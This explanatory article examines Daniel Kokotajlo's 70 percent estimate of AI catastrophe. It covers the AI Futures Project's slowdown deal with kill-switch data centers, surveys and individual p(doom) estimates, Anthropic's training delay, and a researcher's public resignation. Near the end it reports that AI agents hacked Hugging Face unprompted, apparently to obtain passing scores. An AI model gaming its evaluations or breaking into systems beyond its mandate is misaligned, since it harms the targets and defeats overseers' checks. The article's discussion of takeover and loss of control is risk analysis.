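The plan would require companies to publish their methods, so their rivals could catch up. Kokotajlo wants there to be leading AI companies in several countries, because a government could take over all the companies in its own territory. Publishing the methods would also make it harder to hide a political agenda in a chatbot that 100 million people use.

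The ten extra years create a new danger because the world keeps making chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. If the deal collapsed after a hundredfold increase, a step to superintelligence that would once have taken a year might take five weeks.

Under the plan, the new data centers have kill switches that either America or China can use. In case someone sabotages the switches, America builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. If the other side tried, the owners would destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes that this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers in Virginia or Beijing. Losing the chips would return the world roughly to where it was before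 the deal, a situation he also considers very dangerous.

### Five plans and their odds

The scenario's presidential candidates argue over five plans, which differ mainly in how much they slow AI down.

| Plan | What America does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, with anything from export controls to sabotage or military strikes | No |
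| A | Agrees to develop AI slowly and openly | Yes |
| S | Agrees to shut dangerous AI development down | Yes |

The AI Futures Project cites *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) as its example of Plan S. Under this proposal, a coalition led by America and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe AI.

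Kokotajlo calls Plan D the default, though he thinks it less likely than not. The host of the Lawfare podcast noted that after the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had lowered its chance from 30 to 20 percent and raised Plan A's from 15 to 18. The other 62 percent is for Plans B, C and S and anything not on the list. He was encouraged that more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for ways to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly agreed with them. Still, when 80,000 Hours asked whether people would solve alignment, his overall view was that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

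Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent, or roughly the odds in Russian roulette. If his overall figure is still 70 percent, the average risk in every other future, *r*, follows from

0.70 = P(Plan A) × 0.15 + (1 − P(Plan A)) × *r*

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, which gives these results:

| Chance of Plan A | Average risk if something else happens |
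|---|---|
| 5% | 73% |
| 15% | 80% |
| 18% | 82% |
| 20% | 84% |

If the average risk without Plan A is 80 percent, raising the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent lowers the overall risk only from 70 to 68 percent. A 50 percent chance of Plan A would lower it to a little under 50 percent. So Kokotajlo can believe a good plan exists and remain very pessimistic, because he doubts governments will adopt it.

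The gap between 15 and 80 percent is probably larger than the effect of the deal itself, because governments willing to sign it would be unusually worried about AI and might have handled the danger better even without it.

### Would China agree, and would it cheat?

The authors think China would agree because it is behind, and a deal that keeps the two countries level is better for China than losing. Its leaders also have the same reasons as America's to fear an AI that nobody controls. It is harder to explain why America would give up its lead, but Kokotajlo says winning the race wouldn't help if the winner lost control of its own AI.

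Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Kokotajlo's team makes a race with China seem winnable by talking about it so much. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies build largely on American progress.

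If China cheated as much as it could, it might hide the 1.5 percent of its chips that inspectors had missed, leaving it with about 1/67 of its original computing power. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, research would be about seven times slower, so work that would have taken 18 months would take more than ten years. This is close to the authors' estimate that a secret project would need over a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion. But the secret project could also use everything the open ones published, and a much more efficient algorithm could make a small number of chips enough.

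A reader of the announcement thought this second possibility would make the plan fail, and wanted governments to restrict the sharing of research rather than require it. The AI Futures Project replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. The authors had hoped that companies would put less effort into new algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret. According to a podcast producer in the same discussion, Romeo Dean has since conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

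Another reader doubted that regulators could manage that. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method, which everyone would copy before an overworked American agency could persuade the president to complain. He thought rules like this could slow progress by at most half, and that governments would do better to destroy the factories that make AI chips, because factories are much easier to find than ideas. The authors said destroying the factories might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have a bigger advantage over everyone else. Their model of secret projects didn't clearly favor either plan.

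### What would the delay cost?

People who want faster AI progress dislike the plan because superintelligence could cure diseases and make everyone richer, and anyone who dies before it arrives won't benefit. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance.

Plan A would hardly feel like a slowdown. By the mid-2030s, AIs as good as human experts would do most of the work, only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs, and governments would limit economic growth to one doubling a year. A payment to every citizen would replace wages. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 on this path. Some people would still die who might have lived if superintelligence had arrived safely in 2030, but racing is a poor bet even for most of them if it carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe.

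This reply depends on the forecast behind it being right. If AI changes the world slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the economy will not double fast enough to make up for the delay, and the two governments will have taken control of an industry for little reason.

That control worries people even if Kokotajlo is right about AI. Governments would decide who gets chips and how capable an AI may be, and an official could use those powers against a company the president disliked. Kokotajlo thinks publication is the best protection, because outsiders could see if two companies did the same thing and the regulator punished only one. Inspectors from other countries would see it too. Courts and legislatures would still need to act to stop the abuse. Alexander admits that holding back chips and algorithms for much longer than planned might take measures that look authoritarian, which is another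 reason the authors want to finish within a decade or two.

### What the companies have done so far

The employees who encouraged Kokotajlo had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 names on it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

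Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on November 30, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He argued that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what people choose to do and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Kokotajlo would agree with him on at least that point.

Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an explanation reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted time to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more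 than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are also moving to safety work.

The next day Lifland (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The project's forecasters modeled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

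The effect is so small because research goes on during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep running smaller experiments and looking for better algorithms, with help from the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, they can use whatever they have found, so the model should be better than the one they would have trained in November. The main loss is the extra help the new model would have given them if it had been ready sooner. Losing two and a half days of progress in six weeks is like doing research about 6 percent more slowly for that time, while other companies don't slow down at all.

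Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait with each model that advances the frontier. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of these waits using the AI Futures Project's model. It found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both waits have a larger effect than the training delay, probably because they apply to every new frontier model instead of just one. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even the 60-day wait falls far short of Amodei's year or two and the ten years Plan A would take.

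Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. That is a fair criticism of the 14 days as a way to gain time. It is less fair to the training delay, which also gave Anthropic six weeks to make one model safer, and the length of a delay doesn't measure how well the company used it.

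Amodei and Kokotajlo's team disagree most about how much time people need to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks the right choices can make it very small, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so America probably can't slow down for long enough on its own.

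Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China insisted on racing, he would fall back on Plan B. His schedule is more urgent than the one in *AI 2040*, where the new president makes the deal after the 2028 election. By November the team expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, a deal made in 2029 could come too late.

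## How 70 percent compares with other estimates

Most people who have estimated the risk put it much lower than Kokotajlo does. AI researchers typically said 5 or 10 percent in 2023. Experts on a 2026 panel typically gave 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is fast. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they were answering different questions.

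### AI researchers in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. The survey had three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw at most one. That outcome is close to Kokotajlo's "all humans dead or something similarly bad", so this comparison is fairer than most.

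| Cause of the catastrophe | Period | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Any date | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | Any date | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On each version of the question, at least 41 percent of people put the chance at 10 percent or more. But on a related question, only one in ten gave outcomes as bad as extinction a chance of 25 percent or more. Kokotajlo, who was already saying 70 percent that year, would have been an outlier.

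In the last row of the table, people who read about losing control of AI gave higher answers than people who read about AI in general, as also happened in 2022. This is odd, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' average date for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question's wording, but their answers about extinction hardly changed. Kokotajlo has also kept his 70 percent estimate while changing his dates, so he isn't unusual in treating the two questions as nearly separate.

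Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also complained that speculation about the far future distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. They were objecting more to the topic than to the number. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the method, saying that it deliberately asks questions in several ways and reports how much the wording matters. It says it also compared the demographics of people who answered and people who didn't, though that comparison can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

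### Superforecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get a better answer by making people argue. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, its 2022 tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The 169 participants worked through four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100:

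| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The organizers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate, but Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that this didn't happen. The two groups' final estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by about a factor of eight.

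Their records so far don't settle who was right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. More questions resolve in 2030. The organizers write in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that they hope these will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

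The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the institute's newest figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026. The forecasters considered two futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years.

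| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid future assumes most of the first half of Kokotajlo's case, since he expects AI roughly that capable by 2030. Even in that future, the median expert puts the risk at only 10 percent. Accepting his dates would therefore raise that expert's estimate from 2 to 10 percent. To reach 70 percent, the remaining 60 points would have to come from the second half of his case, about what goals such AIs would have and whether people could stop them. Some of the more optimistic forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

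The panel was asked about deaths, however, so its estimate excludes a takeover in which people survive but lose power to AI, and includes a deadly disaster followed by recovery. Even if people survived in half of the catastrophes Kokotajlo has in mind, his comparable figure would be 35 percent, more than three times the panel's.

Combining the two rows into one overall risk requires a probability for the rapid future. The institute once reported that probability as 23 percent. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, it had actually asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the world looked most like the rapid future, and it corrected the wording after titotal and others objected.

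### Who answers, and what they have read

People who choose to attend an event on AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the mean was 50.5 percent and the median was between 40 and 60 percent. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced a lot since 2023, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

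Even among people who work on these dangers, 70 percent is high. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100, from any cause. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. Nine of them gave 70 percent or more.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others saw future AIs as agents that would try to protect themselves. The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like power and survival.

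This may mean that people are unworried because they haven't heard the arguments, or that people who find the subject silly don't read about it. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers. But 42 percent of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and that reason for calm has become much weaker since.

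Researchers may have grown more worried lately. In the 2023 survey, about 35 percent said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. However, the two surveys had different samples and questions, and researchers can favor slowing down even if they think the risk is fairly low.

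### Ten individual estimates

Individuals' estimates are harder to compare than survey results because each person chooses which question to answer. Axios has collected several, including those of Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei. Two others come from people at AI companies in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports on Evan Hubinger, whose statement drew wide attention. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, who called his own figure "ridiculously high".

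| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None reported |
| Bentham's Bulldog, philosophy blogger | 2.6% | January 2026 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | No deadline |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within ten years |
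| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | September 2026 | Extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | June 2024 | Existential catastrophe | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Paul Christiano, former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute | 46% | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
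| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | October 2026 | Not defined | If someone builds superintelligence |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | March 2026 | "All humans dead or something similarly bad" | None clearly stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Above 95% | Undated | Everyone dies | If someone builds superintelligence with current methods |

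Hubinger's 10 percent covers a much narrower outcome than Kokotajlo's 70 percent. It is the chance that AI kills everyone, and the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) gives the period as the next decade. Kokotajlo's figure also includes permanent disempowerment and has no end date. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI catastrophes would leave people alive, and that half of the fatal ones would come after 2036. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies by 2036 would then imply a 40 percent chance of something at least as bad as permanent disempowerment at some date (0.10 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40). That is still below 70 percent, but the two men may disagree much less than their headline figures suggest.

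Hinton's own impression is that the risk is above 50 percent, but he lowers his estimate to between 10 and 20 percent because other people he respects are less worried. How much Kokotajlo adjusts for other people's views is unclear, but his 2023 remark that anyone below about 20 percent was being very unreasonable suggests that he doesn't adjust much.

Some of Kokotajlo's closest colleagues are also less pessimistic, even though they share most of his views on how AI will develop. According to Bentham's Bulldog, Lifland and Alexander put the risk at about one in three, roughly half his estimate.

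### Christiano's 20, 22 and 46 percent

Christiano tried to clear up this kind of confusion in April 2023 by publishing his answers to several versions of the question. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out how they fit together. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labor obsolete, and gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building it. The total has three parts:

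| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano saw a 15 percent chance that AIs built by people would take over, and another 7 percent chance that those AIs would stay under control but build smarter ones that took over. He put the chance that most people die within ten years at 20 percent, with 11 percent from takeovers and 9 percent from other causes. His estimate for extinction would be lower, because the 20 percent includes any outcome in which more than half of humanity dies.

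A reporter could therefore write that Christiano puts the risk at 20, 22 or 46 percent without misquoting him. Kokotajlo's wording seems closest to the 46 percent estimate, although his arguments are nearly all about takeover, which Christiano put at 22 percent. In odds, 70 percent is about 2.7 times as high as 46 percent and more than eight times as high as 22 percent.

Christiano's numbers assume that people make a realistic effort to prevent a takeover. If they made no effort, he would have put the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent instead of 22. He also warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, and said that on different days he might say 33, 50 or 66 percent, the last of which is close to Kokotajlo's 70.

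He has since sounded more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He may now expect the danger sooner without having raised his overall estimate.

### How five stages make 2.6 percent

Bentham's Bulldog worked out his estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the title is literally true. He broke the path to disaster into five stages and asked how likely each was, given the ones before it:

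1. People build superintelligent agents (90 percent).
2. Ordinary training doesn't make them safe (30 percent).
3. More sophisticated alignment methods don't either (30 percent).
4. Near misses don't lead people to shut the AIs down (40 percent).
5. The AIs are able to kill or disempower everyone (80 percent).

The result is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6 percent. He called even this a "totally fucking insane" risk for the world to run. He originally put the last stage at 70 percent, which gave a result of 2.3 percent, but raised it to 80 percent after learning that an advanced AI could probably run on a personal computer.

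The total depends heavily on the two alignment stages. The table changes only those and leaves the other three alone.

| Ordinary training fails | Better methods fail too | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 30% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 10.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 18.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 28.8% |

Doubling both numbers quadruples the total. But someone certain that alignment will fail would still only get to 29 percent, because Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would probably shut down AIs that had tried something terrible and failed. To reach 70 percent, the five stages must average about 93 percent, so Kokotajlo must also be much more pessimistic about near misses. The Hugging Face attack is limited evidence on that point, since the companies slowed down somewhat but didn't stop, and Bentham's Bulldog had said he was counting on warnings more dramatic than Chernobyl.

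Harms, who works on alignment at the institute Yudkowsky founded, replied that the calculation is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to get a number that is too low because they don't revise the later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier stages happen, leave out other routes to the same outcome, and are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100 percent.

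To illustrate the first problem, suppose there is a one in three chance that alignment is hard, in which case each method fails 80 percent of the time, and that otherwise each fails only 5 percent of the time. Each method alone then fails 30 percent of the time, as in the original list. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods also fail rises to 72 percent. Using that number in the third stage raises the total from 2.6 percent to 6.2 percent.

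Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out. One rogue AI might do enormous damage even if nearly all the others are aligned, people might gradually lose control through competition, or somebody might use an obedient AI to kill. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse, though, and put the chance of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 percent. Adding that brings the total to between 10 and 11 percent, which is the better figure to compare with Kokotajlo's broadly worded estimate.

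Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the fallacy. He said that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had gone badly, and that people often make the opposite mistake of believing a long story without multiplying the chances of its parts. He seems right that multiplying isn't a mistake in itself. The choice of stages can also raise the estimated risk. Harms pointed out that if humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, with a 99 percent chance of surviving each year, the chance of disaster is 63 percent.

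### The case against p(doom)

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) argued that people should drop the term because they use it for different things. One person means the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, another means the chance over the next two centuries, and a third means the chance if someone builds superintelligence. A commenter imagined two people who both expect AI to disempower humanity but not to kill it. One says 90 percent and the other says 5 percent because only the first counts disempowerment as doom, so they think they disagree.

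King also objected to how people use the numbers. He said listeners who aren't used to probabilities for one-off events tend to dismiss both the number and the worry. He thought a high p(doom) had become a way to show membership in the AI safety community, which could push stated estimates up. He recommended describing a specific event to people who understand probability, and using ordinary words like "risky" with everyone else.

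There is also no base rate for AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of other houses, but nobody has a sample of civilizations that built superintelligence. Past predictions of human extinction have all failed, but that is a weak reason for skepticism, since nobody would be around to record a prediction that came true.

Without data, the wording of a question can change people's estimates enormously. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but the effect is a good reason not to read much into a gap between 5 and 10 percent.

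Such forecasts are also very hard to score. If no catastrophe ever happens, that will count against Kokotajlo, because a 10 percent forecast gives that outcome three times the probability that his does (90 percent versus 30), but it won't prove he was unreasonable. If everyone dies, no one will be left to score the forecast. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates probabilities like these, presumably including himself, is "really just making a wild guess".

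Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that governments shouldn't base policy on guesses like this, and should prefer measures that would help even if the risk is negligible. One critic fairly asked why they didn't also want measures that would help if the risk is high. An unreliable estimate could be too low as easily as too high, so its unreliability isn't evidence that the true risk is small.

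### Why people give numbers anyway

Yudkowsky, whose figure is the highest in the table, has also told people not to use p(doom). A reply in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* defended rough probabilities for anyone trying to prevent a takeover, because their choice of what to work on depends on how likely a takeover is if AIs scheme against their developers, if they don't, or if a careful company has a three-year lead. The reply's writer agreed that "doom" is too vague and preferred to name the event.

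Words are hardly more precise than numbers. LeCun and Hubinger could both say that AI carries "some risk" without revealing that their estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Numbers also let people find the source of a disagreement, as Harms did when he went through the five stages one at a time.

But these estimates deserve wide margins of error. A commenter on King's post suggested treating any p(doom) as accurate only to within a factor of ten. If that factor is applied to the odds, 70 percent becomes a range from 19 to 96 percent. Christiano's and Irving's estimates fall inside it, as do Amodei's and the upper end of Hinton's range. The median estimate among AI researchers in 2023 falls outside it, as does Hubinger's if his figure is close to 10 percent.

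The differences between these estimates don't matter for some decisions. *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* argues that a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough reason to try to pause AI, and that higher estimates generally don't change what people should do. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action at that level. Someone who accepts either threshold would have reason to want strong rules even if the risk were far below Kokotajlo's 70 percent.

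The size of the estimate matters more when the remedy is also dangerous. Suppose an international deal would halve the risk from AI but carry a 6 percent risk of its own, from a war over enforcement or a government that used its new powers to stay in charge forever. Someone who puts the AI risk at 70 percent would expect the deal to remove 35 points of risk and add 6, and should probably accept it. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, the deal would remove only 5 points and make the world slightly less safe.

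## September to December 2026: the warning reaches the wider public

Kokotajlo's March segment got modest press coverage, mostly from small or specialist outlets such as Telecomlive and The CSR Journal. In September a much less well-known researcher made a similar claim, and Anderson Cooper had interviewed him on television by the next day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists earlier warnings from AI insiders but doesn't include Kokotajlo's appearance.

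### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, most of it at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The rest of the thread explained why:

- AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.
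- The people building them believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", though many executives sound calmer in public than in private.
- Many people at OpenAI haven't taken in how much is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first.
- A private company shouldn't take this gamble. Preventing a global race may require something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

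The second point is a report of what other people believe, and Coxon attached no probability to it. The host of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) credited him with a figure of roughly 10 percent, but that figure was Evan Hubinger's. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but he didn't call it fake.

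Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied less than two hours later that Coxon was right. He gave his own estimate and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Several other colleagues also backed Coxon, though Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, which had interviewed Coxon before he posted, told PBS he could have imagined them distancing themselves. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that even Dario Amodei, whose company Coxon had just left, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

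The next day Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. In a published statement quoted by Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...", and in that case "most people could die". The structure of his position is close to Kokotajlo's, in that he expects loss of control under a stated condition and treats mass death as a possible result.

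### How many people saw it

The table compares Coxon's posts with two earlier resignations over safety. The older figures come from Lichtenberg, and the newer ones from copies of the posts in Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

| Post on X | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma on leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |
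| Coxon's first post | September 2026 | 169 million by mid-September |
| Coxon's post on AI killing everyone this decade | September 2026 | 24 million by September 10 |

Fortune (2026) probably overstated Coxon's reach when it reported that Coxon had reached more than 100 million people overnight, since one person can view a post several times. The post about extinction got far fewer views than the first one, which accuses two companies of recklessness and mentions death only in the phrase about gambling.

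Ramkumar thought the warning reached the wider public because Coxon was leaving the industry, had worked at two leading companies, and spoke after several incidents in which AI systems had hacked other organizations. Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI over safety, but he went on television four months before the attack on Hugging Face. Lichtenberg thought Americans were more receptive to a warning about AI than they would have been in 2023 or 2024 because they had already turned against data centers.

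He also describes what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's huge audience isn't a reason to believe him more than the people who said much the same earlier.

### Coxon on *The Daily Show*

Coxon appeared on *The Daily Show* on October 5. *Jon Stewart Stunned by Whistleblower Who Warned AI Could Threaten Humanity* (Previty, 2026) reports that Stewart asked Coxon when he had first seen the danger in his work, and that Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face attack. He described a group of AIs that had worked together "of their own accord" on a hack nobody had told them to carry out.

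That fits METR's findings but leaves out that the agents were trying to break into systems mainly to get passing scores. Without that detail, a viewer could easily have thought the agents had turned on people.

Stewart said he was "dumbstruck" and asked how many people in the industry had spoken up, guessing ten or fifteen. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the July statement asking for ways to slow AI development, although signing a statement is a smaller step than resigning.

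Coxon and Kokotajlo largely agree on why this is happening. Both say companies are racing toward AI that improves itself, don't know how to control it, and each have a reason not to stop first. Coxon's timeline, the end of the decade, is also close to Kokotajlo's "something like five years". But Kokotajlo gave his own, very high estimate of the risk, while Coxon mostly wrote about his colleagues. Coxon also sounds more hopeful. He wrote that he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more likely.

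Coxon and *AI 2027* also describe the danger differently. Coxon told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator* (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*). In *AI 2027*, the AI is charming and useful until it no longer needs people.

### Gary Marcus's rebuttal

On September 10, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, responded to the Cooper interview in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus defended Coxon against people who had lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Some critics said six weeks, while Previty gives four months. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies believe, but he also thought those people know little about how the world works outside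 their specialty.

Coxon hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone, so Marcus took Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the best available version of the case. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets out the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

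Marcus's objections amount to four things that would all have to be true for AI to kill everyone by 2030:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence in time. He says AI isn't superintelligent yet, though it presumably will be eventually.
2. The AI tries to take over. He doesn't think machines are trying to do this now or will be soon.
3. People fail to unplug it.
4. The takeover kills every last person. He has never seen anyone explain convincingly how that would happen.

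The first of these objections looks weaker than when he wrote it. Two months later METR published its findings on Anthropic's speedup, and Kokotajlo's team moved its dates earlier. But the tests in which AI agents did poor research on their own support the objection. "Not yet" is still true, but it is now a weaker reason to rule out 2030.

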